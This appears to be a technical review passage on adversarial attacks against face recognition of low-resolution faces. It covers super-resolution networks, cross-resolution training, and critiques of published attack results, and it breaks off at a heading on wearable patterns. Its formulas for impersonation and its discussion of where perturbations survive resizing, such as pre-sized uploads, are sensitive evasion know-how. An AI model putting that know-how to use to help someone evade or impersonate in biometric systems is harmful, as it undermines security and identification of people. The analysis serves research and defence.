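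### Networks that enlarge small faces

Some systems enlarge small images with a super-resolution network instead of ordinary interpolation. The network learns from pairs of small and large images how to fill in plausible detail. It can make a small face look much sharper before the system compares it, but it also adds a second neural network to attack.

Ordinary interpolation can't amplify a perturbation by much. With the bicubic weights used earlier, a change of at most 8 in the small image produces a change of at most 12.5 in the large one. A super-resolution network has no such simple limit, and it may strengthen a faint perturbation as if it were real detail.

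Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight networks that enlarge images four times in each direction. For a network *f*, the attack looks for a small perturbation of the original image $X_0$ that changes the output as much as possible:

$$\max_X \|f(X) - f(X_0)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X - X_0\|_\infty \leq \alpha$$

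The attack takes 50 signed gradient steps, much like BIM. It was tested on a small set of photographs, with α at 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. For a network called EDSR, the altered input had a PSNR of 41.37 decibels and the enlarged output had one of 17.05. These values correspond to a typical change of about 2 in the input and 36 in the output, so the network amplified the perturbation about 16 times. The input still looked normal, but patterns like fingerprints appeared across the output. Bicubic enlargement was far more robust.

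The networks that produce the sharpest images tended to be the most vulnerable. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but ESRGAN was also trained against a second network that tried to tell its output from real photographs. On 100 photographs, the attack reduced RRDB's output to 14.59 decibels and ESRGAN's to 9.57. Choi and colleagues explain that this kind of training encourages a network to generate sharp textures, which amplifies small perturbations. Larger networks also tended to be more vulnerable than smaller ones.

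An attacker may not need a copy of the target network. Perturbations computed on a network called CARN reduced the output of ESRGAN, which has a different design, to 15.24 decibels. But perturbations did not always transfer well. Those computed on EDSR left the output of a lightweight version of CARN at 37.74 decibels, a change few people would notice. Choi and colleagues also found single perturbations that spoiled many different images. When they altered only the centre of an image, the damage spread into the untouched area around it.

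Faces in surveillance footage need more enlargement the farther they are from the camera, and a perturbation computed for fourfold enlargement might not work at sevenfold. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that addresses this problem for networks that can enlarge an image by any factor. These networks first turn the small image into a function that gives a colour for any coordinate, including points between the original pixels. The attack divides the image into blocks, samples a few random points in each, and alters the input so that the colours at those points change as much as possible. Neighbouring points change with them, so the same perturbation spoils the output at any size. The attack also needs the same amount of computation however large the enlargement.

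Both studies measure damage to a picture, and neither tests whether a face recogniser would still match it. Severe damage would probably lower the similarity score, which could be enough for evasion, but an operator who looked at the enlarged face would see that something was wrong. For impersonation, the attacker needs a particular face as the result. If *g* is the recognition network and *t* the target's template, he could maximise

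$$\cos\big(g(f(x + \delta)),\, t\big)$$

by following the gradient through both networks. Choi and colleagues mention earlier work that attacked super-resolution in this way to mislead image classifiers and captioning systems. The attacker would need both networks or good surrogates for them, and the perturbation would still have to survive the crop. An operator could avoid the added risk by using bicubic enlargement, but would then give up the sharper detail that the super-resolution network provides.

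## Matching low-resolution faces to high-resolution enrolments

Small faces are hard to recognise even when nobody has tampered with them. In surveillance and forensic work, the enrolment images are often passport photographs or mugshots, while the probe may be only 20 pixels wide and have lost most of the face's detail. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) mapped the parts of an image that a network relies on. For large faces, these were skin texture and features such as the eyes, but for small faces the network relied on the broad shape of the face, which tells fewer people apart.

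Small faces are also rare in training data. In VGGFace2, fewer than 1% of the training images measure less than 32 pixels on their shortest side. *Cross-Resolution Learning for Face Recognition* (Massoli, Amato and Falchi, 2019) measured the effect on SENet-50, a leading network trained on that set. The test used faces from IJB-B, which has about 76,000 images of 1,845 people, reduced to several sizes. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that the network accepted at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

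| Shortest side of the face, in pixels | Compared with an image of the same size | Compared with a 256-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 24.4 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| 32 | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| 64 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| 256 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

When one face was 8 pixels across and the other 256, the network did no better than chance, accepting 0.1% of genuine pairs and 0.1% of pairs of strangers.

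The network matched two 16-pixel images about ten times as often as it matched a 16-pixel image to a large one, even though the two small images hold less information between them. Lost detail therefore can't fully explain the results at 16 pixels. The embedding of a small face must still hold some information about the person, but lie far from the embeddings of that person's large photographs.

This could happen if the network responds to the blur itself, which adds a shared component to the embedding of every small face. Suppose that component is 0.95 and the component in the person's own direction is 0.31. The small face then scores 0.31 against the person's large photograph, which is below a threshold of 0.36, so the system rejects it. But two small faces of different people score 0.95², or about 0.90, so the system accepts them as one person. Massoli and colleagues did not directly measure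 whether the embeddings of different people crowd together in this way, though it would fit their results.

### Shrinking the enrolment image or enlarging the probe

The simplest remedy is to reduce the enrolment images to the size of the probe, so that both are equally blurred. In the table, this raises the share of accepted pairs from 2.3% to 24.4% at 16 pixels, but lowers it from 80.1% to 77.0% at 32 pixels, because it discards detail that the network could have used. The operator also has to keep the original photographs and compute templates at several sizes.

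The alternative is to enlarge the probe with a super-resolution network. But a low-resolution face image could match many different high-resolution faces, so the enlarged image may resemble someone else.

In *Meet-in-the-middle*, Grm, Özata and colleagues (2023) combined the two remedies and tested them on SCface, a dataset of 130 people photographed by surveillance cameras. Each person has one good frontal photograph in the gallery. At the greatest distance, 4.2 metres, the cropped faces average 22×29 pixels. The next table shows the rank-one hit rate as they added each step, for the weakest and strongest of their four recognition networks.

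| Steps so far | Weakest network | Strongest network |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 39.84 | 74.61 |
| Super-resolution doubles the probe's size | 41.23 | 73.07 |
| Program blurs the probe in 16 ways before enlarging it and keeps the best match | 50.92 | 74.15 |
| Program reduces gallery images to the size of the enlarged probe | 60.61 | 86.61 |
| Program adds noise, blur and other damage to the gallery images | 70.61 | 90.00 |

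For the strongest network, almost all of the gain came from changes to the gallery. Doubling the probe's size with super-resolution alone made little difference, and enlarging it eightfold lowered the hit rate to 52.92%. The best version of the full method combined three enlargements and reached 93.53%.

Those figures come from searches of a small gallery in which every person searched for was enrolled. A watchlist search would be harder, because most people who pass a camera are not on the list. Keeping the best of 16 versions gives each stranger 16 chances to resemble somebody on the list, which would probably raise the number of false alarms. Grm and colleagues did not test this.

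### Mapping both sizes into a common space

Other methods learn to produce similar embeddings for a person's low- and high-resolution faces without altering the images. Deep Coupled ResNet, for example, has a shared trunk trained on faces of several sizes. Two branches convert the trunk's output, one for large faces and one for small, and training brings their results for the same person closer together. Each probe size needs its own pair of branches, so the system must choose the right pair for each probe.

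In the comparison by Grm and colleagues, Deep Coupled ResNet, a specialised method, reached 73.3% on SCface at 4.2 metres after training on some of the people in that dataset. Their strongest network, a general-purpose one trained on 17 million photographs, scored 74.61% with no remedy for low resolution. The two tests used different selections of people, so the small difference means little, but the general-purpose network did about as well as the specialised method.

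### Training one network on mixed sizes

Massoli and colleagues wanted a single network that would place a face correctly at any size. They began with two copies of SENet-50. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed throughout. The other, the student, can change all its parameters. Training on each photograph goes as follows:

1. The teacher receives the photograph at full resolution and computes its embedding.
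2. The program decides at random whether to reduce the student's copy. The probability starts at 0 and rises in a straight line to 1 by the end of training.
3. To reduce the copy, the program picks a whole number *k* from 3 to 8 and makes the shortest side 2ᵏ pixels long, which gives 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256.
4. Bilinear interpolation returns the copy to its original dimensions. The program then scales the shortest side to 256 pixels and cuts out a random 224×224 region for the student.

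The average VGGFace2 photograph is 137×180 pixels, so a setting of 128 hardly reduces it and a setting of 256 doesn't reduce it at all. So even at the end of training, about a third of the student's images keep nearly all their detail.

The student learns by lowering the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \|F_T(i) - F_S(i')\|_2^2$$

where *i* is the full photograph, *i′* is the student's copy, and $F_T$ and $F_S$ are the two networks' embeddings. The first term rewards the student for naming the right person. The second, with λ set to 0.1, rewards it for imitating the embedding that the teacher gave the large photograph. This directly addresses the misplacement, because the student has to put the small face where the large one belongs.

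The researchers settled on this procedure after simpler ones failed. Training from scratch on mixed sizes produced very poor networks. Starting from the finished SENet-50 and reducing images at a constant rate, with no teacher, helped with small faces, but the share of genuine full-size pairs accepted fell from 89.8% to 73.4%. With the teacher and the rising rate, it fell only to 85.4%. They introduced both changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

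The following results are for IJB-B, before and after retraining. The enrolment images were at 256 pixels for verification and at full resolution for the searches. The last column gives the percentage of enrolled people missed when 1% of searches for strangers return a false candidate.

| Probe size, in pixels | Genuine pairs accepted | Rank-one hit rate | Missed in a search that may include strangers |
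|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 → 27.2 | 0.1 → 23.1 | 100 → 95.6 |
| 16 | 2.3 → 66.3 | 3.2 → 64.5 | 99.9 → 65.4 |
| 24 | 57.4 → 75.9 | 51.7 → 75.1 | 87.6 → 50.5 |
| 32 | 80.1 → 82.2 | 76.2 → 81.1 | 53.2 → 41.2 |
| 64 | 89.0 → 84.9 | 86.7 → 83.9 | 29.1 → 36.8 |
| 256 or full | 89.8 → 85.4 | 87.7 → 84.4 | 26.8 → 36.4 |

Results were similar on IJB-C, a larger dataset of the same kind. The share of genuine pairs accepted rose from 3.1% to 70.2% for 16-pixel probes and fell from 91.6% to 87.8% for large ones.

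Massoli and colleagues put the loss at high resolution at about 4% and say that the gain on small faces outweighs it. Their assessment is fair for verification, but in the searches that included strangers, the share of full-size probes missed rose by almost ten percentage points. An operator whose probes are mostly large would be better off with the original network, or could use both networks, choosing by face size.

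The published version, Massoli, Amato and Falchi's *Cross-resolution learning for face recognition* (2020), also lists SCface among its test sets. In a later study, Massoli and colleagues attacked the retrained network and found that cross-resolution training had made it more resilient.

### Faces that a camera captured small

In all the IJB tests, software shrank the faces. Shrinking a good photograph removes detail but does little other damage. A face that was already small when the camera captured it may also suffer from motion blur, sensor noise and compression, and the person is seldom looking at the lens. The eyes and mouth can be so indistinct that the recognition system aligns the face wrongly.

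TinyFace is a set of face images that were originally captured at low resolution. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes it as 169,403 images of 5,139 people, cropped from crowded scenes and averaging 20×16 pixels. Most of the images are unnamed and serve only to make the gallery harder to search. Retraining SENet-50 without using TinyFace raised its rank-one hit rate on the set from 45.2% to 58.6%. Training on mixed sizes without the teacher and the rising rate gave only 46.0%.

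Real surveillance footage was much harder. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018) introduced QMUL-SurvFace, which has 463,507 faces of 15,573 people and an average face size of 24×20 pixels. In deciding whether two faces showed the same person, the original SENet-50 was right 56% of the time and the retrained one 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. In searches that included people who were not enrolled, retraining raised the area under the curve of correct identifications against false alarms from 6.4% to 13.8%.

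Training on real footage made a bigger difference. CentreFace, an older network, scored 7.6% on that last measure after training on web photographs alone and 37.3% after further training on QMUL-SurvFace. Reduced web photographs are evidently a poor substitute for real footage, but labelled surveillance faces are expensive to collect.

#### Why super-resolution hardly helps

Cheng and colleagues also tried five super-resolution networks on QMUL-SurvFace. At a false positive identification rate of 10%, CentreFace placed the right person among its top 20 candidates in 13.8% of searches without super-resolution and in 11.1% to 13.1% with it, depending on the network. VggFace, the weakest recogniser, gained slightly on some measures, perhaps because it takes large inputs.

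The researchers trained the super-resolution networks on web photographs that software had reduced, because surveillance faces have no large originals to learn from. This mismatch between training and test images can't be the main problem. When the researchers repeated the test on other web photographs, reduced to 24×20 pixels, the best super-resolution network raised CentreFace's figure only from 14.0% to 14.1%, and the other two lowered it.

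Another explanation is that super-resolution networks learn to match pixels rather than preserve identity. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) trained a super-resolution network that also had to keep the face's embedding close to that of the large original. A strong recogniser's rank-one hit rate on TinyFace still fell from 71.08% with ordinary interpolation to 52.23% with super-resolution. Further training with a second module that adapts the enlarged image raised it to only 63.95%. Super-resolution also gives an attacker another network to exploit, so interpolation looks like the better default.

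#### When better test results mean worse recognition

Luevano and colleagues also retrained a compact network on photographs that software had shrunk to various sizes and enlarged again. Shrinking them to 28 pixels worked best when software had also shrunk the test faces, raising average accuracy from 78.85% to 80.74%. On TinyFace, the same training lowered mean average precision, which measures how near the top of the list a person's images appear, from 52.55% to 49.31%. Shrinking the training photographs only to 56 pixels raised it to 54.68%.

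The researchers think the main problem is that shrinking images in software doesn't reproduce real blur and noise, but their results suggest that alignment matters too. With a simpler alignment method, training at 28 pixels raised the TinyFace score from 47.24% to 48.51%, so whether this training helped or hurt depended on the alignment method. They also tried more realistic damage, with random blur, noise and compression, and scored 53.74%. But that version also had a different first layer and a smaller input, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the damage.

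Luevano and colleagues got their largest gains on software-reduced faces by training a student model to imitate a teacher, but on TinyFace this did slightly worse than plain retraining. That result is somewhat at odds with the 13-point gain that Massoli and colleagues reported. The difference may be because Massoli's student was trained on many image sizes, whereas each of Luevano's was trained on only one.

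### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Newer models score well above the 58.6% on TinyFace. FaceMoE reaches 76.18%, and an ordinary network of similar design, trained only on web photographs, reaches 74.40%. Most of the improvement since 2019 therefore seems to come from better general-purpose networks and training sets. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because Luevano and colleagues warn that differences in alignment can shift TinyFace results by tens of points.

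Further training on small faces can make a network less accurate, even on small faces. When Narayan and Patel trained an ordinary network on TinyFace's own training images, its TinyFace hit rate fell from 72.74% to 71.32%, and it also got worse at large faces. The new training overwrites what the network had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. FaceMoE is designed to limit this by replacing some layers with three parallel subnetworks and sending each patch of the image to two of them. Some subnetworks can then adapt to small faces while others change little. In their tests, the complete design added about one percentage point to the TinyFace hit rate.

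Networks small enough for a phone remain less accurate. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reports rank-one hit rates of 46.1% to 49.6% on TinyFace for its four mobile models.

TinyFace compares small faces with other small faces. BRIAR, a US government-funded dataset, is closer to matching a poor probe against a good enrolment image. Its gallery has 86,958 controlled images of 615 people, and its probes are degraded video clips. On BRIAR, FaceMoE accepted 81.27% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 1%, but only 42.36% at 0.01%. On IJB-S, with surveillance footage on both sides, it found 14.85% of enrolled people when 1% of searches for strangers raised a false alarm. At that setting, it would miss about 85 of every 100 enrolled people without any attack, so a test of an evasion attack on such footage has to report how often the system misses unaltered faces.

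## Attacks on low-resolution probes

A network is less sure of a low-resolution face, so a smaller alteration may change the result, but the attacker also has fewer pixels to alter. In *Cross-Resolution Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experiment on how resolution affects these attacks, and found that low-resolution faces were easier to attack. However, they probably altered the images after software had enlarged them, so the attacker would have had more pixels to work with.

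### A test with probes of four sizes

The gallery held 8,631 templates, one for each person in the VGGFace2 training set. Massoli and colleagues picked 100 of these people at random and took ten correctly classified photographs of each. They reduced the 1,000 photographs until the shortest side measured 16, 24, 64 or 256 pixels, enlarged them to 256 pixels, and cut out a 224×224 square. The gallery stayed at full resolution.

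They attacked two SE-ResNet-50 networks: the standard one, trained on ordinary photographs, and the version they had retrained on faces of mixed sizes. The attacker had full access to both.

Both networks had trained on the people in the test, which made recognition much easier. Without an attack, the standard network found the right person for 79.5% of the 16-pixel probes. In their earlier study, Massoli and colleagues reported that the same network scored 3.2% on IJB-B, whose people it had not trained on. The retrained network scored 96.7% and 64.5% on the two tests. The results at 16 pixels may therefore not apply to deployed systems, which mostly recognise people who were not in the training data.

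### Changing the label

The first set of attacks tried to make the network assign a probe to the wrong person, with each of the 8,631 people as a class. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of probes for which the attack succeeded, first for the standard network and then for the retrained one. The elastic-net rows use an L1 weight of 1.

| Attack | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
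|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (JSMA), changes of 10% | 76.1 / 65.5 | 61.8 / 62.8 | 25.5 / 17.1 | 11.5 / 6.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10 steps | 82.9 / 86.4 | 72.9 / 83.3 | 45.9 / 52.8 | 32.7 / 37.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Elastic net, 10 steps | 83.4 / 72.6 | 85.1 / 94.4 | 50.2 / 86.9 | 27.9 / 73.8 |
| Elastic net, 100 steps | 98.5 / 97.5 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 98.7 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.6 |

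With 10 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the standard network on 82.9% of the smallest faces and 32.7% of the largest. With 100 steps, it succeeded every time at every size. Higher resolution therefore made the attack take more work but did not prevent it. The extra work was modest. The attack searched ten values of its constant *c*, so using 100 steps required at most about 1,000 gradient computations per face instead of 100.

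The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change but sets no upper limit on its size, and Massoli and colleagues do not report how large the changes were. Those at 256 pixels could have been several times stronger than those at 16, so the 100% row doesn't show that large faces were as easy to alter invisibly as small ones.

Some of the apparent successes at 16 pixels may also be photographs that the network already misclassified without an attack. The researchers don't say whether they checked that it classified the photographs correctly before or after shrinking them. In the standard network's searches, 20.5% of the unaltered 16-pixel probes returned the wrong person as the top match, so its classifier probably got many of them wrong too. If we remove errors at that rate from every size, the 10-step Carlini-Wagner attack changed the label of about 78% of the remaining probes at 16 pixels,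 72% at 24 and 33% at 256. The trend is slightly weaker but still clear. It also held for the retrained network, which recognised almost all of the unaltered small faces but was much easier to fool at 16 pixels than at 256.

Not every attack follows the trend. On the retrained network, the 10-step elastic-net attack succeeded least often at 16 pixels (72.6%) and most often at 24 (94.4%). The 100-step version was also least successful at 16 pixels, though only slightly. With changes of 50% instead of 10%, the saliency-map attack's success rate on the same network rose from 97.0% at 24 pixels to 100% at 64, then fell to 69.6% at 256. Massoli and colleagues claim only that success falls with resolution "on average", and the table supports little more than that.

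### Matching the target's template

A system that compares embeddings does not use the classifier's label, so the researchers also searched the gallery with the altered faces and reported a hit rate. For an ordinary probe, a hit means that the top match is the right person. For an altered probe, they say that a lower hit rate indicates a more resilient network, so a hit apparently means that the top match is the attacker's target.

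| Probe | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (right person on top) | 79.5 / 96.7 | 95.3 / 98.8 | 99.8 / 99.4 | 99.9 / 99.7 |
| Saliency map (JSMA), changes of 10% | 12.1 / 11.9 | 10.7 / 9.8 | 12.9 / 9.4 | 12.2 / 13.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10 steps | 10.9 / 10.8 | 6.5 / 9.3 | 6.1 / 5.5 | 3.7 / 5.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 7.6 / 9.2 | 4.1 / 9.3 | 6.1 / 3.6 | 2.3 / 4.6 |
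| Elastic net, 10 steps | 44.8 / 20.8 | 38.0 / 25.7 | 26.7 / 20.1 | 25.5 / 21.7 |
| Elastic net, 100 steps | 34.8 / 17.3 | 30.3 / 16.5 | 20.7 / 17.4 | 16.8 / 17.2 |

At 256 pixels, the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack changed every label on the standard network, but only 2.3% of the altered faces had the target as their nearest template. Massoli and colleagues similarly found in *kNN-guided Adversarial Attacks* that few classification attacks came close to the person they were meant to imitate.

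More steps raised the success rate against the classifier but lowered the hit rate, probably because these attacks keep shrinking the perturbation after the label changes. With only 10 steps, the search stops before the perturbation has shrunk to where it barely changes the label, so the embedding remains further from the original person.

When 2.3% of the faces match the target, the other 97.7% may match the right person or some third person. The study doesn't separate these two outcomes, so its low hit rate can't show how often the attack evades recognition.

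#### Which images the hit rate counts

The two tables are inconsistent if both describe all 1,000 probes. On the retrained network at 256 pixels, the saliency-map attack changed 6.9% of the labels but had a hit rate of 13.0%. It is hard to see how an attack could give the target's template to almost twice as many faces as it gave a wrong label.

The hit rate is probably a share of the faces that had already fooled the classifier. Here that would be 69 faces, and nine hits out of 69 is 13.0%. The standard network's 12.2% in the same row equals 14 hits out of 115. If this reading is correct, some of the hit rates come from very few images, and with 69 images the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

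### Feature attacks on small faces

The feature attack, which moves the embedding towards the target's template, did much better in the search. Massoli and colleagues present its results only as curves, on a hit-rate scale that starts at around 40%. Only one classification result in the table above reaches that level.

They call this a fundamental result for the attacker, but some of the advantage comes from how they set up the test. The feature attack stops when the target's template is the nearest in the gallery, which is what the hit rate measures, while the classification attacks did not use the gallery. The advice to use feature attacks is still sound, because a real attacker would choose the method that works on the system at hand. But it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if every attack had continued until it passed the same similarity threshold.

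At 16 pixels, the targeted feature attack almost never succeeded on the standard network, while an untargeted version easily reached 100%. According to the researchers, this is because the network can't produce meaningful embeddings for such small faces. If so, an untargeted attack needs to change the scores only slightly. Suppose a small face scores 0.31 against its own template, 0.30 against the closest stranger's and 0.05 against the template the attacker wants it to match. The untargeted attack only has to close a gap of 0.01, while the targeted one has to close a gap of 0.26 and overtake every other template as well. For about a fifth of the probes, the untargeted attack may not have needed to change anything, because a wrong template was already the nearest.

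Other research also suggests that very poor face images lose their distinct positions in the embedding space. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (2023) used 11,707 nearly unrecognisable faces to form a cluster, which served as a reference for judging the quality of other images.

But this explanation can't be complete, because the standard network ranked the right person first out of 8,631 for 79.5% of the unaltered 16-pixel probes. The embeddings of those probes therefore still held a good deal of information about identity. Massoli and colleagues cite their earlier study for the claim that the embeddings are meaningless, but that study tested people the network had not been trained on. The limits on steps and pixel changes may account for some of the failures.

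The retrained network did not share this immunity at 16 pixels. It correctly placed small faces among the templates of large ones, and this seems to have let the attacker reach his target. A network that barely recognises anyone at 16 pixels is hard to steer towards a chosen person, but that resistance is no use to an operator who needs the network to recognise faces.

### Whether training on mixed sizes makes a network more robust

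Massoli and colleagues call it "undeniable" that the retrained network resists attacks much better at every resolution, but their figures support this for only some attacks.

Small differences between rates may be due to chance. For 1,000 independent probes, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points for a rate near 10% and about 3 for a rate near 50%. The true margins are wider because the probes include ten photographs of each person, which tend to succeed or fail together. If all ten always agreed, the test would have only 100 independent results, and the margins would be about 6 and 10 points.

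The elastic-net attack gives the best evidence that retraining helps. At 16 pixels, its 10-step version had a hit rate of 44.8% on the standard network and 20.8% on the retrained one. This gap remains even under the extreme assumption about sample size. The gap was still large at 24 pixels but had almost disappeared at 256, where the rates were 25.5% and 21.7%.

The other rows hardly support the claim. Against the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, the retrained network did worse at 16, 24 and 256 pixels and better at 64. The two networks' saliency-map rates, shown above, differ by less than 4 points at every size. Against the elastic-net attack with a smaller L1 weight of 0.1 and 100 steps, the networks were also about equal, at 17.5% and 13.8% for the smallest faces and 6.2% and 5.3% for the largest.

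If the hit rates leave out the faces that failed to fool the classifier, they also make the retrained network look more robust at high resolution than it is. At 256 pixels, the 10-step elastic-net attack changed 27.9% of the labels on the standard network, and 25.5% of those faces matched the target, or about 7% of all probes. On the retrained network, it changed 73.8% of the labels, and 21.7% of those faces matched the target, or 16% of all probes. The table below repeats this calculation for every size.

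| Share of all probes that matched the target | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net, 10 steps: standard | 37 | 32 | 13 | 7 |
| Elastic net, 10 steps: retrained | 15 | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Elastic net, 100 steps: standard | 34 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Elastic net, 100 steps: retrained | 17 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

By this measure, retraining roughly halved the attack's success on the smallest faces and made the network somewhat easier to attack on the largest. This is plausible because retraining improved recognition of small faces but reduced accuracy somewhat on large ones. Against feature attacks, the researchers report that retraining helped more clearly at 64 and 256 pixels, while the two networks were similarly resilient at 24. The retrained network was still not robust in general, since the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack changed every label on both networks.

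### Searches that include strangers

In a second kind of search, the researchers removed 50 of the 100 people from the gallery, so half the probes showed someone who was not enrolled. They then lowered the threshold until the search missed only 1% of enrolled people, and reported the share of unenrolled people who set off a false alarm.

Without an attack, the standard network's false alarm rate at this setting was 1.0% for 256-pixel probes and 75.0% for 16-pixel probes. For faces altered by a classification attack, it was between 93% and 100% at every size. These high rates mean that the attack failed, because 99% of the altered faces matched their targets only when the threshold was so low that nearly every stranger also matched somebody.

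No operator would run a watchlist with such a threshold, so these results don't show how dangerous the attacks are in practice. A more useful test would fix the false alarm rate at 1% and count the altered faces that still match their targets. The results are also fragile, because the 1% miss rate depends on about five of the roughly 500 probes of enrolled people.

### Faces captured by surveillance cameras

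The published version of the study adds a test on the surveillance photographs in SCface, which were taken at three distances and in which the faces were already small when captured. The table gives the percentage of images whose label the attack changed, again with the standard network first.

| Attack | 4.2 metres | 2.6 metres | 1.0 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (JSMA), changes of 10% | 97.2 / 33.3 | 94.6 / 25.9 | 64.7 / 18.5 |
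| Carlini-Wagner, 10 steps | 94.4 / 80.6 | 98.8 / 82.5 | 88.0 / 62.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Elastic net, 10 steps | 88.9 / 30.6 | 90.4 / 37.9 | 65.1 / 21.6 |
| Elastic net, 100 steps | 100 / 83.3 | 100 / 91.6 | 97.4 / 80.1 |

Retraining looks much more useful here than it did on VGGFace2. At 4.2 metres, the saliency-map attack changed 97.2% of the labels on the standard network but only 33.3% on the retrained one. The gap was nearly as wide for the 10-step elastic-net attack. PGD, which the researchers ran only on this dataset, reached full strength at about 50 steps and then succeeded almost every time on both networks.

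Massoli and colleagues do not say how many images they attacked, but they probably used 36 at 4.2 metres, because every percentage for that distance is a whole number of thirty-sixths. The margin of error on the 33.3% would then be about 15 points. The gap between the two networks is far larger than that, but the difference between 4.2 and 2.6 metres is not, and in several rows the attack did slightly better at 2.6 metres. The attack's success rate drops consistently only at 1.0 metre.

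It is also unclear what a changed label means in this study. The networks' classifiers name people in VGGFace2, and the people in SCface are presumably not among them. Either the researchers trained a new classification layer, which they don't mention, or the attack replaced one wrong name with another. In the second case, the result would still measure how easily the output changes, but it would be weak evidence of whether an attacker could evade a watchlist or impersonate someone on it. The study reports no gallery search for these images.

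The cameras captured the faces at low resolution, but the attack was digital. The researchers altered the image files, and nobody wore anything designed to fool the recognition system.

### Where the attacker changes the image

An attacker who alters a colour image after the software has enlarged and cropped it to 224×224 pixels can set 150,528 values. An attacker who alters a 16×16 capture before the software enlarges it can set only 768, and the crop from 256 to 224 pixels discards about a quarter of those.

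The study doesn't state whether the perturbations were added before or after the images were enlarged. It describes shrinking, enlarging and cropping as image preparation, and only then describes the attacks. Most of the attacks came from Foolbox, a software library that normally alters the network's input, so the perturbations were probably added to the enlarged image. That would also explain why the smallest faces, which have the fewest pixels of their own, were so easy to attack.

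Enlarging a face from 16 to 256 pixels wide turns each original pixel into a block of 256. Using the earlier linear model of resizing, we can roughly estimate that an attacker who could change only the small image would keep between about 5% and 100% of the effect.

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, also found a large difference when attacking detectors that judge whether a picture belongs to the same collection as the training data. The pictures measured 32×32 pixels and had to be enlarged to 384×384 for the network. Fort ran the same attack on the small picture and on the enlarged one, each time changing no value by more than one step on the 256-step brightness scale.

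| Detector's score | No attack | Attack before enlargement | Attack after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98 | 93.11 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11 | 90.13 | 71.84 |

The figures are the percentage of pairs, one picture from each collection, that the detector puts in the right order, so guessing would give 50. The attack did little damage when applied before enlargement. When applied to the enlarged picture, it could change 144 times as many values, and it made the first detector worse than guessing. Fort used 32 altered pictures in this comparison and did not test face recognition, but the mechanism should be the same.

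Theory also supports this. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common networks to very small input changes grows with the square root of the number of input values. Going from 768 to 150,528 values would multiply vulnerability by 14. Training could change that factor, and the proof compares networks with different input sizes, whereas here a single network receives an enlarged image.

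#### Two meanings of low resolution

Other experiments seem to contradict the finding that small images are easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, each at a single size between 64 and 400 pixels. The smallest change that fooled a network on 90% of the pictures generally shrank as the pictures grew. For a ResNet-50 that classified seeds, with the pictures denoised first, the typical change per value fell from about 2.2 at 64 pixels to 1.1 at 400, on a scale from 0 to 255. The additional change needed to produce a chosen label, rather than any wrong one, also shrank.

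In that experiment, a smaller picture meant a smaller input, so the attacker had fewer values to change. In the face experiment, the input was always 224×224, and only the detail in the face varied. Less detail made the attack easier, but a smaller input would have made it harder. The face study apparently didn't measure the second effect, so we can't tell from it which effect is stronger when both apply.

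*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) suggests one reason why a lack of detail might help the attacker. It links vulnerability to the gap between the number of input values and the number of dimensions in which the images actually vary. A 16-pixel face enlarged to 150,528 values has an unusually wide gap, because 768 values could hold the same information. The paper's experiments used images of digits, clothes, dogs and churches, and widened the gap by adding grey borders or increasing the resolution. A simpler explanation may be enough for faces. People look more alike when they are blurred, so the second-best match is close behind the best one and a small change to the image can reverse their order.

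The effect of resolution also depends on the type of attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) tested several attacks on face portraits and ordinary photographs at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, using a detector to catch altered images. The detector caught FGSM, BIM and PGD more easily as image size increased, but the Carlini-Wagner attack was equally effective at every size. With enough steps, it also reached 100% success at all sizes in the face experiment.

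#### What this means for a real camera

An employee or someone who has broken into the server might be able to change all 150,528 values after the resizing step. But a person with that access could probably change the stored templates or the reported match, so they would have little need for an adversarial image.

The results at 16 pixels matter most for services that accept faces already cropped and correctly sized. An attacker could enlarge a small photograph, perturb it and then upload it, and the service would leave the perturbation almost intact.

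A person who walks past a surveillance camera can do neither, so the study does not directly measure his chances of fooling it. The high success rates for small faces therefore do not show that distant people can easily fool a camera.

### Patterns worn at a distance

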